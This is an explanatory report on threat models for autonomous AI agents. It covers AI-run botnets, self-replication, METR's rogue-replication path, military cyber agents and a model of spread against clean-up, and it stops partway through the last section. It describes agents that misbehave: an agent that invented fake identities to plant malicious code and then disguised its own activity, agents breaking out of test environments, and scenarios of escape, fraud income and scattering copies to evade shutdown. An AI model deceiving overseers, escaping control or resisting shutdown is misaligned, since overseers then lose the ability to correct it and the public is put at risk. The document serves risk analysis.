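# Threat models for autonomous AI systems: persistent high-volume harm compared with catastrophe

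## The two kinds of harm and how they differ

An autonomous AI system, or AI agent, is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human approval. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI developer Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a "persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked devices. Security specialists quickly expressed doubt. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) collected objections ranging from the cost of computing power to the variety of networks that make up the internet.

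This disagreement is partly about facts, such as how much hardware a capable model needs, and partly about which harm people have in mind. The internet has had botnets almost from the start, and most people who deal with them treat them as a chronic nuisance. Amodei suggested that an AI-run botnet could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which is the scale of a disaster. *Persistent high-volume harm* is damage from an operation that runs for months or years, does moderate damage to each of many victims, and returns after partial removal. *Catastrophic harm* is mass death, or economic loss of at least billions of dollars, from one event or one irreversible process. An AI-run botnet could cause either kind.

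### Two meanings of "threat model"

In security work, a threat model describes the attackers, attack paths and defences relevant to a particular target. A hospital's security team, for example, would list the criminals who extort hospitals, the ways into its network (such as an old server or an employee who opens a malicious attachment) and the defences against them.

AI policy people mean something wider. For Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a threat model sets out, step by step, the way something an AI can do might end up hurting people, together with an estimate of the probability and the size of the damage. It has no particular target. Borrowing a scheme from NIST, the US standards agency, they sort such accounts by the type of attack, the capability behind it, the actor who carries it out and the outcome. Their own case is narrow: malicious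 software that destroys data on many machines, an AI model good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to make it possible, any attacker at all, and economic damage above $1 billion. (Nobody has settled how big a loss has to be before it counts as catastrophic; they point to a $1 billion line in California law and a $100 billion one at the developer OpenAI.)

Amodei describes an attack, an actor and an outcome in his warning, but says little about the capability or the steps in between. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify addressed this gap when telling Sabin that the useful question is what "take over" means operationally. For a threat model in the security sense, that means asking which networks would be taken over and by what route. A threat model in the policy sense doesn't need a named target, but it still needs the steps, because nobody can check a probability without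 them.

### Botnets, worms and models that copy themselves

The operator of a botnet breaks into thousands or millions of badly protected devices and then gives them all orders at once. Android TV boxes, smart appliances and security cameras are typical targets, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), and typical orders are to send spam, spread malware or flood a company's servers with junk traffic. The devices usually keep working, so their owners have little reason to check them. A takedown is a joint effort by police, companies and network operators to disable a botnet.

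Halstead and Righetti define a worm as malicious software that moves from one computer to another without the attacker having to break into each one separately. Some worms need a victim to open an attachment, while others spread without any action by the victim. What a worm does after it infects a computer depends on a separate component, the payload, so you can infer very little about the kind of harm from how the malware spreads. A single attack can involve both a worm and a botnet, though the terms are often used as if they were alternatives. The Storm Worm of 2007 did no direct damage to the machines it infected but added them to a botnet, which its operators used to attack anti-spam websites and security companies. NotPetya, which Russia released against Ukraine in 2017, was also a worm, but its payload destroyed data.

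Ordinary malware can do only what its makers programmed it to do. In 2016, criminals built the Mirai botnet out of routers and internet cameras. It ran on several chip designs, but Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a study of Mirai, explains in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that each new design needed human work. An AI agent might do that work itself.

An AI agent self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself, including its model, on another machine. RepliBench, a test suite built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, splits this into four abilities: obtaining resources such as money or computing power, copying the model's files from wherever they are stored, installing them on a new machine, and staying on that machine for a long time. An agent needs all four to spread. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to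 a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes an "AI worm" as one that carries the model in its payload, or downloads it from a public website, and then runs it on the victim's hardware.

In the Anthropic team's experiments, several cheap devices each held a piece of one model. Bailey told Engadget that this falls short of full propagation, and that a real AI botnet would more likely install a small coordination tool on each device and take its instructions from elsewhere in the network. The dispute is partly about terms, but it also matters in practice because a machine that holds only a fragment of a model can't restart the whole operation alone.

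Whether anyone can cut such an agent off depends a lot on the kind of model it runs on. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. With a closed model, the file stays on the developer's servers and users send requests to it, so the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it, so the developer can't shut it off. Developers do train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but Chris Canal, who heads the testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that removing those safeguards is easy. Sabin reports that Anthropic's head of threat intelligence has seen several attackers move to open models after running into the safeguards on Anthropic's own. An open-weight model still needs computing power, which whoever runs it has to pay for or steal.

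### Four properties that get run together

Whether a botnet or a one-day disaster is worse depends on four separate factors. Probability is the chance that the harm happens within a stated period. Damage per event is how much harm a single incident does. Duration is how long the operation keeps causing incidents. Reversibility is whether the people affected can get back to where they were.

Halstead and Righetti use the standard method of multiplying probability by damage. An attack with a 20% chance of happening this year and a cost of $10 billion has an expected damage of $2 billion for the year. They count only the first major attack because later attacks depend on how people react to it (with better defences or copycat attacks), and because AI developers' safety frameworks, the published policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, are designed for sudden catastrophes.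 Counting only the first attack seems right for worms that destroy data, but it leaves out how long an attack lasts, which accounts for most of a botnet's cost.

The figures in this table are invented. The two harms have the same expected cost and differ in everything that goes into it.

| | Fraud botnet | Data-destroying worm |
|---|---|---|
| Probability within ten years | 80% | 10% |
| Damage per event | $500 per victim | $40 billion in one outbreak |
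| Duration | 5 years, with 2 million victims a year | 2 days |
| Reversibility | High: banks refund victims, owners reset devices | Low: records without a backup are gone |
| Cost if it happens | $5 billion | $40 billion |
| Expected cost | $4 billion | $4 billion |

Two million victims a year at $500 each is $1 billion a year, or $5 billion over five years, and 80% of that is $4 billion. The worm's figure is also $4 billion, which is 10% of $40 billion.

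The two totals are sensitive to different errors. Suppose nobody can get rid of the botnet and it runs for fifty years at the same rate. Its cost if it happens rises to $50 billion, more than the worm's, though no single day would have felt like a disaster. A mistake about duration can therefore outweigh everything else in the botnet's column. The worm's total is most vulnerable to a mistake about probability, which experience is slow to correct. A decade without an outbreak has a 90% chance if the true risk is 10% per decade, and a 98% chance if the true risk is 2%. Ten quiet years therefore barely distinguish the two, whereas the botnet's first year would give defenders usable data.

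Average losses also don't show whether people can recover from the harm. A bank can budget for $500 refunds, but a hospital that has lost its patient records to a worm is not helped by the fact that there was a 90% chance the worm would never strike. When the harm is mass death, dollar estimates don't mean much.

Reversibility can refer to the damage or to the process that causes it. A sudden harm may be easy to undo. The Melissa worm of 1999 shut networks down purely through the traffic it generated, and Halstead and Righetti expect recovery from such worms to be quicker and easier than recovery from worms that damage data. Conversely, an operation may be permanent even if every individual loss can be refunded. Zhou and Freeman expect an AI replicator on household devices to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch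 off. The Anthropic team, quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, recommends preparing for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay".

Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably stop or correct an AI system, is irreversible in this second way and could begin with almost no damage. Low-damage incidents therefore worry Amodei. He concedes that the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hurt nobody and cost little, but he still treats it as evidence about how a more capable swarm would behave.

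### Who directs the agent

The shape of a harm leaves open who, if anyone, is steering. Crossing the two gives eight cases.

| Who directs it | Continuing harm | Sudden harm |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal | Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras (2016) | Melissa, a worm that choked networks (1999) |
| A state | The SolarWinds spying operation (2020) | NotPetya, a worm that destroyed data (2017) |
| A developer or tester whose system misbehaves | An agent that kept trying to plant malware in an open-source project (2026) | OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face (2026) |
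| Nobody | A slow replicator living on insecure devices (hypothetical) | A replicator that breaches data centres at speed (hypothetical) |

None of the examples in the criminal and state rows involved AI agents. They are included because AI is now entering these existing roles. In September 2026, Google and Anthropic both described new cases of criminal and state hackers automating attacks with swarms of agents, according to Sabin. How much that matters depends on how many people fill each role. Halstead and Righetti estimate, from a small survey, that there are about a million hobbyist hackers, between 100 and 1,000 groups at the level of well-known criminal gangs, and about five top-tier states. From 1998 to 2005, individuals regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made that much harder. If AI makes it easier again, a very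 large number of hobbyists could do the kind of harm in the criminal row.

A state that directs an attack may be unable to control its effects. Russia designed NotPetya to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it did severe harm around the world. The SolarWinds attack stayed much closer to its purpose. Spies got in through a routine software update and read their victims' files for months. Halstead and Righetti leave this kind of harm out of their model because they see no good way to put a figure on stolen secrets.

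The developer row is the new one. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access, and one of them invented several fake identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. When somebody flagged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity, as Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* recounts. This is a small-scale example of persistence, though it did far less damage than a botnet. The Hugging Face break-in took a weekend. A security company's faulty update in 2024, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals worldwide, is a better measure of how large a sudden accident can be when nobody intends harm.

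People disagree about whether "rogue" is the right word for such agents. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* that OpenAI's agents did exactly what the company had trained them to do, inside a badly secured test environment. A narrower definition avoids most of this dispute by calling an agent rogue only if it acts outside the control of any person or organisation, whatever its goal. OpenAI's agents misbehaved, but they were not rogue by this definition, because they ran on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could stop them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Gulf News that an agent might become rogue by arranging to run on a cloud provider's hardware and either paying its own bills or running without the knowledge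 of the people paying.

This does not require a motive. For example, a criminal's agent that keeps working after its owner goes to prison would qualify. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes agents that break into other people's systems, agents that break out of their test environments, agents that escape fully, and agents that infiltrate an organisation as insiders. By October 2026, Sourbut considered the first two to have happened and the other two to be hypothetical but perhaps near. Cases in the "nobody" row require full escape.

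A botnet, then, can belong to a criminal, as Mirai did, or to no one, like the "digital slime mold" that the Anthropic researchers imagine spreading over insecure devices. Control of a botnet could also pass to someone else or be lost. Someone who releases an agent-run botnet built on an open-weight model may find that it no longer follows their instructions. The botnet would then move from the criminal row to the bottom one, though its victims would see no difference.

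A botnet can be a continuing harm or cause a sudden one. Its continuing harm is mostly spam and floods of traffic, and Halstead and Righetti rank it below data-destroying worms because the damage from a flood depends so heavily on its target. In 2016, the operators of the Mirai botnet attacked Sony's PlayStation Network and, apparently by accident, also hit Dyn, a firm whose servers help browsers find websites. Many users in the United States and parts of Europe suddenly could not reach Amazon, PayPal or Twitter.

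A botnet could also be a step towards something larger. The Anthropic researchers suggest that an AI replicator might use cheap devices as a foothold and then break into data centres, whose processors would give it far more computing power and let it grow faster. Their experiments did not show this. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the likelihood of AI models spreading on their own as "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

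The probability of the larger disaster is the chance that an AI-run botnet appears, multiplied by the chance that it then gets into data centres, multiplied by the chance that nobody stops it there. With invented figures of 80%, 10% and 25%, the result is 2%. Evidence that AI-run botnets are coming affects the first figure but has almost no bearing on the other two. Bailey makes the same distinction, telling Engadget that self-replicating models "are in the future" but that whether they will have the consequences Anthropic describes is "a completely open question".

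## Scenario arguments for each threat model

Bailey's open question concerns the steps between an AI agent copying itself and a disaster. People who take the disaster seriously usually answer with a scenario that breaks the harm into steps and gives a reason to think each one is possible. Scenarios matter a lot in this debate because the decisive event, an agent escaping for good, was still hypothetical when Sourbut reviewed the incidents in October 2026. Their quality varies, since some set out every step so that a critic can dispute a specific one, while others go from a worrying incident to a very large number in a sentence.

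### METR's rogue replication model

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. Its authors, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, describe how a population of AI agents could come to live on the internet with nobody in charge of it. The path has six steps:

1. Escape or release. An agent gets out of its developer's systems, or someone who holds a copy of the model sets it running and lets go.
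2. Income. The agents earn money, by honest work or by crime.
3. Computing power. They rent, buy or steal machines that can run the model.
4. Growth. Copies that earn more than they cost to run pay for further copies.
5. Evasion of shutdown. The copies scatter, so that police and cloud companies who find some of them miss the rest.
6. Harm. A large population that nobody can switch off does serious damage.

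The paper's example for income is business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and gets an employee to pay a false invoice. Its estimate is that agents with 5% of that market would take hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That implies a market of at least $4 billion and assumes the market wouldn't change, but it probably would. Human gangs also have AI tools and would compete for the same payments, and banks would tighten their checks as losses rose. Still, agents would need far less than 5% to get started.

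Turning money into computing power is harder. Suppose a high-end AI chip rents for $2 an hour. Running ten thousand of them all year would cost about $175 million, which fraud on that scale would cover. But Clymer, Wijk and Barnes disagree with one another about whether a rogue population would get past 10,000 such chips. One difficulty is that it is much easier to find the sellers of computing power than to protect the victims of email fraud, and sellers can ask customers to identify themselves. The agents also become easier to spot as their population grows. Their best defense is to spread out, as in METR's scenario, where they form a network of hidden computing clusters and a raid on one leaves the others running.

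The sixth step looks like the weakest. In the first five, the agents are running a fraud business. Their income is their victims' loss, so a population that takes $300 million a year does about that much direct damage, plus cleanup costs. At that rate, it would take more than three years to reach the $1 billion threshold in California law. To cause a catastrophe, the agents would have to do something other than steal, such as commit sabotage or hire themselves out to someone who wants thousands of tireless hackers. That could happen, but it doesn't follow from the first five steps.

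METR later gave the replication threshold a lower priority, and the path itself offers one good reason for doing so. An agent that can earn more than criminal gangs, hide from the police and then cause a catastrophe would be dangerous long before it escaped, whether in its developer's data centre or in a criminal's hands. A test of whether a model can copy itself mostly gives warning of the early steps, which do the least harm.

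### What Amodei infers his botnet from

Amodei's warning is much shorter and more alarming. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) dates it to 12 September 2026, so six to twelve months later is March to September 2027. Amodei wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of building the botnet by then, which leaves open whether any swarm would try.

He reasons from the Hugging Face break-in, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together against a target that nobody had given them, and from the recent speed of AI progress. He says that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. In his view, a more capable swarm that was as misaligned as OpenAI's (that is, as ready to pursue aims its developer never intended) could have done catastrophic damage.

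The assumption that the misbehaviour stays fixed is open to doubt. Sabin notes that the agents were taking a hacking test before release, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous behaviour) turned off. Agents told to hack without these filters may be a poor guide to the agents people will actually use. Amodei replies that similar though milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This reasonably answers anyone who blames one careless company, but it leaves open whether the behaviour will get better or worse as developers work on it.

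The larger gap is in the middle steps of the scenario. The July incident is evidence about the first of METR's six steps. The agents broke out, but only briefly and on OpenAI's own computers, so the incident doesn't show whether a swarm could support itself, find its own hardware or survive a determined clean-up. The warning's claim that the harm would be "persistent" depends on those three abilities.

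The damage estimate of "hundreds of billions" also has no derivation, so readers can't check it. It is at least fourteen times the damage done by the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which together came to somewhat more than $14 billion. That isn't absurd for a swarm that keeps adapting. According to Franzen, Sam Altman, the head of rival company OpenAI, publicly agreed within hours that the industry needs to pace itself. His support adds little to the argument, because the post Franzen quotes is about policy and does not mention a botnet.

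### Cyber weapons that outlive their orders

Dubber and Lazar (2025) make a more detailed argument that autonomous AI could cause outright catastrophe in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, which considers software that plans and carries out cyber operations for a state without human direction. They use the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's definition of catastrophe, an event of low or unknown probability that would cause enormous losses. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami is near the bottom of that scale. They found no public evidence, as of mid-2025, that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they thought that independent decision-making in real networks was the least developed of the required capabilities.

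They complain that earlier work by AI safety researchers describes loss of control in vague terms, usually involving a superintelligence, while experts on military ethics worry mostly about armed robots. A robot that escapes control runs out of fuel and ammunition, so the result is something like an industrial accident. Software needs no supply lines and can copy itself, so a fairly ordinary AI system could do what people usually expect only from a superintelligence.

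The catastrophe scenario depends on two further claims. First, Dubber and Lazar argue that states will build agents to target electricity, fuel and water because they see threatening these services as a way to coerce and deter each other. A smaller power without nuclear weapons might even want a cyber "dead hand", which retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts the country off. Competition would push states to deploy such agents before testing them properly.

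The second claim is that an agent could survive attempts to shut it down. It could keep copies on many networks, split a model across machines in different regions and store each piece more than once. When defenders took some machines down, the rest would reroute and set up replacements. Defenders could never be sure they had found every piece. Dubber and Lazar admit that running a model in scattered fragments limits its speed and stealth, because the fragments must keep exchanging data over poor connections. They regard this as an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years.

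The claim about motive is weaker than the claim about survival. A state has to show an enemy what it can do in order to coerce it, but revealing a foothold in a power grid shows the enemy what to remove. Ben Buchanan makes this objection in *The Hacker and the State*, which Dubber and Lazar cite on coercion. He thinks cyber operations are good for changing the situation in one's favour but bad for sending signals. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen found that cyber operations between rival states won political concessions only 4% of the time from 2000 to 2014, usually alongside sanctions or military threats. A dead hand has the same problem, since it can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it.

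States have other reasons to build such agents, though. An intelligence service would like an agent that can spy inside a network for months without contacting its operators. An army that wants to disable an enemy's grid on the first day of a war has to get into it well beforehand. So the incentive remains, but it is weaker. Which version of the incentive is right matters because an escaped agent starts with the purpose its makers gave it, and one built to spy is a smaller problem than one built for sabotage.

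The agent would also have to stay outside human control. An operator might lose control because the agent's goals drift, because an attacker hijacks it, or because several agents interact in ways nobody planned. The agent would then need to pay for its own computing, keep roughly the same goals as it adapted, and resist its developers' attempts to reprogram it or to use a kill switch like the one that stopped WannaCry. Early agents would probably fail at one of these and stop operating. If some succeeded, the most likely result would look much like present-day cybercrime. The agents would remain permanently on badly protected machines, and constant policing would keep the problem at a fairly stable size.

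Two developments could upset that balance. If agents learned to improve themselves efficiently from experience, they might get ahead of the people hunting them. They might also find a protector. Scam compounds in Myanmar already pay local militias to leave them alone, and a rogue agent posing as an ordinary criminal gang could make a similar deal for a safe place to keep its chips. The danger would then come from the agent's lack of restraint. States that could badly damage a rival's economy mostly don't, because they fear retaliation and because the damage may spread back to them. Neither risk would deter an agent with a crude order to disable an enemy.

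Dubber and Lazar expect a rogue agent to appear as "a persistent, low-visibility presence" rather than a single dramatic event. Early on, their catastrophe would look just like a botnet that does moderate harm. It would be worse because of the systems the agent can reach. An operation hidden inside water and power companies could cause almost no loss for years and then a very large one in a day.

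Disaster could also happen without a rogue agent or persistence. Some military satellites and networks carry both ordinary and nuclear command traffic. An agent sent to disrupt an enemy's conventional forces could accidentally disable part of its nuclear warning system, and the enemy might take this for the start of a first strike. A Russian missile reaches American soil in about 25 minutes, so there would be little time to explain. Cyberattacks between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, and no government treated even NotPetya as a cause for war. But past attacks on civilian companies are a poor test of a scenario with so little time to correct a mistake.

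### Money, hardware and the meaning of "take over"

Security specialists have focused their criticism on the middle steps of these scenarios. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, begins with what an escaped agent would need: computing power, storage, memory and a way to pay for them. Income is the easy part. An agent that works around the clock can get by on very small payments, and a single bug bounty, the reward a company pays for a report of a security flaw, might cover several months of computing. Honest work probably wouldn't pay for training a new model, but crime might, since Rohlf puts the average ransom payment in 2024 at about $5 million. Up to this point Rohlf, a sceptic, nearly agrees with METR.

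The disagreement is about breaking into other people's machines instead of paying. Rohlf gives several reasons why self-spreading worms, common until the 2010s, became rare. Spies and criminals preferred to exploit software flaws quietly, so the flaws a worm needs became too valuable to use on one. Newer systems made it harder for intruders to run their code. Defenders learned to cut off outbreaks in progress, companies fixed flaws sooner, and the internet came to run on more varied software. Attackers can also rarely study a remote server closely enough to find a reliable way in. In October 2024, Rohlf judged autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no existing model had the hacking skill.

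Only part of that verdict has held up. Rohlf thought the nearer danger was an agent breaking out of its own test environment, which it can examine from the inside, and Franzen reports that OpenAI's models have since done this through a previously unknown flaw. The statement about skill is out of date, because Sabin reports that researchers at the firm Calif have used AI models to help build a worm that hijacks WeChat accounts and spreads to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything.

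Better hacking skill also weakens two of Rohlf's reasons for the decline of worms. An agent that can keep finding new flaws has less reason to hold back the ones it has, and one that adapts its attack to each machine can cope with more variety. Quick patching and organised clean-up still hinder it. Defenders can also use the same models to find flaws first, and Rohlf expects this to help them more than it helps attackers. However, a small hospital or a regional water company may take years to benefit.

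Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that a swarm of AI agents has "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A hijacked camera costs a criminal almost nothing to keep, he said, whereas a swarm depends on either a provider that can cut it off or computing power that the attacker has to pay for.

The best reply is that most machines in the botnet wouldn't need to run the model, as in the design that Bailey expects. Dubber and Lazar point out that modern malware often arrives in stages, with the full program going only to machines that have the resources for it. An AI agent could put its model on idle AI chips or neglected cryptocurrency farms and leave a loader of a few kilobytes everywhere else. In response to the objection that defenders would notice the transfer of files as large as the model's, they cite four cases in which hundreds of gigabytes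 left company networks without anyone detecting it in time, including the MOVEit compromises of 2023 and a leak from AT&T in 2024.

Those cases involve copying a large file once. Running a large model every day is harder to hide, because it uses electricity and occupies expensive chips that their owner usually wants back. So the constraint Lee describes seems real, but it limits how large an AI botnet could grow more than whether one could exist. Lee's argument is compatible with a few hundred neglected chips directing a great many cheap devices, but not with a botnet across the whole internet.

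Dhamani's question about the phrase "take over" matters because the difficulty depends on what the phrase means. Dhamani is very probably right that the variety of networks makes it almost impossible to run code on most of the world's connected machines, but that variety gives much less protection against agents taking control of a few companies whose software everybody uses. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few such providers to have a global effect, and that swarms could do billions of dollars of damage today.

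"Take over" might also mean that nobody can remove the agents, in which case a botnet on a small share of machines could qualify. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti argued to Sabin that a swarm needn't be perfect to be dangerous, since thousands of agents making decent decisions very quickly would cause real disruption. But agents that nobody can remove would be a chronic nuisance rather than the sudden disaster that compromised software providers would cause. Amodei's sentence combines "the entire internet", "persistent" and a cost in the hundreds of billions, and an argument for one of these doesn't establish the others.

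### Whether moderate harms add up to a catastrophe

Some philosophers think the two threat models are connected, because enough persistent harm can lead to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive hypothesis from an accumulative one. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligence kills everyone or permanently cripples humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

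The difference is partly one of definition. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, not "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Someone who follows Ord will look for the moment when the agents take over, while someone who follows Kasirzadeh will look at the state of hospitals, banks and courts beforehand, because the final event may be quite ordinary.

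Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, sets out a similar view as three claims. AI will cause several distinct harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons and unemployment. These harms will interact, making the total much worse than the sum of the parts. The total will be bad enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Bales assumes a future in which no single actor dominates, change stays slow enough for people to follow, and no AI system has boundless ambitions. Rogue swarms therefore play no part at the start of the scenario. An AI takeover comes in only towards the end, as something a weakened society would be less able to prevent.

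The argument depends mostly on how harms interact. Bales relies on a general mechanism, in which some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with any harm, rather than on specific pairs that make each other worse, such as cyberattacks that leak the designs of AI-developed weapons. Frequent attacks take up money, attention and skilled people. At the peaks of the Covid pandemic, British hospitals had little capacity left for anything else, and people who live through one disaster after another can lose the energy to respond. Inequality, disinformation and a wealthy class that can pay to escape the harm would weaken the response further.

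Let *d* be the damage that attacks add each year, and let *r* be the share of the existing backlog of damage that people repair each year. The backlog then settles at *d*/*r*. If attacks add 2 units a year and people repair half the backlog, it levels off at 4 units. If they repair only a tenth, the same attacks push it towards 20. Suppose that society breaks down at 10 units. A backlog that starts at zero would pass that point in the seventh year at the lower repair rate, and never at the higher one. The accumulation argument therefore depends mostly on *r*. If a growing backlog also slows repair, as Bales suggests, it may never level off.

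Botnets on their own, however, have existed for more than two decades without any obvious loss of the ability to fight them. The worms of 1998 to 2005 seem to have strengthened that ability by prompting better security. Even WannaCry, which Bales uses to illustrate severe harm, cost the British health service £92 million, an amount it could absorb. Bales concedes that some interactions are helpful, such as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation.

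The argument that moderate harm can lead to catastrophe works only for harms that weaken people's ability to respond, so high volume alone isn't enough. A botnet that sends spam, or steals money that banks refund, leaves people as able to respond as before. A botnet weakens that ability if it shuts hospitals every month, exhausts the few specialists who can restore a ruined network, or fakes official messages until nobody believes the real ones. Both philosophers also rely on several kinds of harm occurring together, so a prediction that AI botnets will be common supports one premise of their argument but not the conclusion.

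The accumulative hypothesis is also hard to test as it stands. Kasirzadeh suggests that experts could set critical thresholds by watching trends and precedents, but leaves the assessment of actual values to other work. Without a threshold, ten years of moderate harm would be equally consistent with the hypothesis and with the view that society copes. Measurements showing that recovery is slowing, such as hospitals taking longer to reopen after attacks, would be much better evidence for the hypothesis than a rising number of attacks.

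### What a coherent path is worth

Greg Notch of the security company Expel, who called the malicious swarm "far-fetched", told Sabin that people can endlessly invent science-fiction plots if they never have to show how an idea becomes reality. His complaint is fair against a warning that leaves out its middle steps, but much less fair against METR or Dubber and Lazar, who show their steps and say which ones they doubt.

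Even if every step of a scenario argument is accepted, it shows only that the outcome is possible. Bales acknowledges this and compares the exercise to NASA's planning for a space mission, where engineers ask which failures are plausible enough to be worth examining rather than trying to prove that a part will fail. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?*, a reply to Amodei, also distinguishes anticipation from prediction, noting that people buy flood insurance without knowing whether their house will flood. The comparison is useful but limited, because insurers have flood records from which to set premiums. Nobody has a record of rogue agents, and without one a government can't tell whether it should spend a million dollars or ten billion on the problem.

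Scenario writers also choose which possibilities to include. Bales sets aside the possibility that AI helps defenders more than attackers, because the aim is to understand how things could go badly wrong. That makes sense for planning, but the result can't be used as a forecast. Detail is misleading too, because each added step makes a story easier to picture but can only lower the probability that events will follow it exactly.

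Reasonable people can reach very different estimates of how likely METR's path is, even if they find all six steps believable. A reader who gives each step an 80% chance once the previous steps have happened gets 26% for the whole path, while one who gives each step 60% gets just under 5%. Other routes to the same harm would raise both totals, by amounts that are equally hard to guess. Settling which estimate is closer would require knowing how often agents succeed at each step, and adding detail to the scenario wouldn't be enough.

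## Whether a spreading AI system could be removed: growth against clean-up

METR's rogue replication scenario includes a step in which copies of an agent spread so widely that police and cloud companies can't find them all. How hard that is to prevent depends on how quickly the agents take over new devices and how quickly people clean up the ones already taken over. Epidemiologists have a simple model for competing rates like these, which we can use to define "hard to remove" fairly exactly.

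### The threshold

Let *N* be the number of infected devices. Each of them infects *b* others per day, and people clean up infected devices at a rate of *c* per day, so the average infection lasts 1/*c* days. The number of infected devices then changes at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = (*b* − *c*)*N*

Suppose each infected device infects others at rate *b* and is cleaned at rate *c*. If *c* is larger than *b*, the population shrinks towards zero. If *b* is larger, it grows exponentially until the agents run short of vulnerable devices. The ratio *b*/*c* is the number of devices that each infected device infects before somebody cleans it. A network that spreads slowly can still grow if clean-up is even slower. The Korea Times makes this point about AI worms, which could spread more slowly than some ordinary malware.

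Suppose that a population doubles every three days if nobody interferes. Then *b* is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 3, or about 0.23 a day. In 30 days the population doubles ten times, which turns 1,000 devices into about a million. To shrink it, defenders have to push *c* above 0.23, which means that the average infection must last less than about 4.3 days. (If researchers measured a three-day doubling time in the wild, it would already reflect some clean-up, and defenders would have to add 0.23 to the rate they had already achieved.)

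A single big clean-up reduces *N* but does not change *b* or *c*. If police and internet providers clean 99% of a million devices in one day and then stop, the remaining 10,000 grow back to a million in 20 days. If they clean 99.99%, regrowth takes 40 days.

Clean-up works best at the start, when a population can die out by luck. If *b* is 0.23 and infections last ten days, each device infects 2.3 others on average, but an outbreak that starts from one device still has a 43% chance of dying out. If it starts from ten devices, the chance is about 1 in 4,000. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to malicious instructions that AI trading agents pass to each other. With the most resistant AI model in the paper, an instruction infects the agent that receives it 10.7% of the time, so an infected agent has to reach at least ten others to infect more than one on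 average. If it reaches 20, the chance of an outbreak is 85%.

### Doubling in minutes or in days

Older worms were much faster. A conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The table compares the three-day example with a worm whose infections double every ten minutes, a figure chosen for illustration.

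| | Slow spreader | Fast worm |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3 days | 10 minutes |
| Infection rate *b* | 0.23 a day | about 100 a day |
| Time from 1,000 devices to about a million | 30 days | 100 minutes |
| Time from 10,000 devices to a million | 20 days | 66 minutes |
| Average infection must last less than | 4.3 days | 14 minutes |

Hardly any organisation can clean a device within 14 minutes of infection, so people can't stop a worm that fast by hand. It infects most of the devices it can reach unless automatic defences stop it or it has a flaw like the kill switch that stopped WannaCry. Defenders who notice the slow spreader at 10,000 devices have nearly three weeks to write a patch, warn internet providers and agree on who does what.

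Slower spread gives defenders more time only if they notice it. A fast worm such as Melissa is easy to notice because of the traffic it generates. A device that infects one other device every four days or so might show no symptoms that its owner would recognise. Starting from a single device, the slow spreader takes 40 days to reach 10,000, and those could be scattered across homes in dozens of countries. If defenders first notice it at a million devices, they have already used up the extra time.

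### What clean-up consists of

The clean-up rate combines several actions with different effects. Restarting a device clears malware that exists only in its working memory, but the device can be infected again until someone patches the security hole.

When devices only ever go back into the pool, the population settles at a level given by

*N* = *K*(1 − *c*/*b*)

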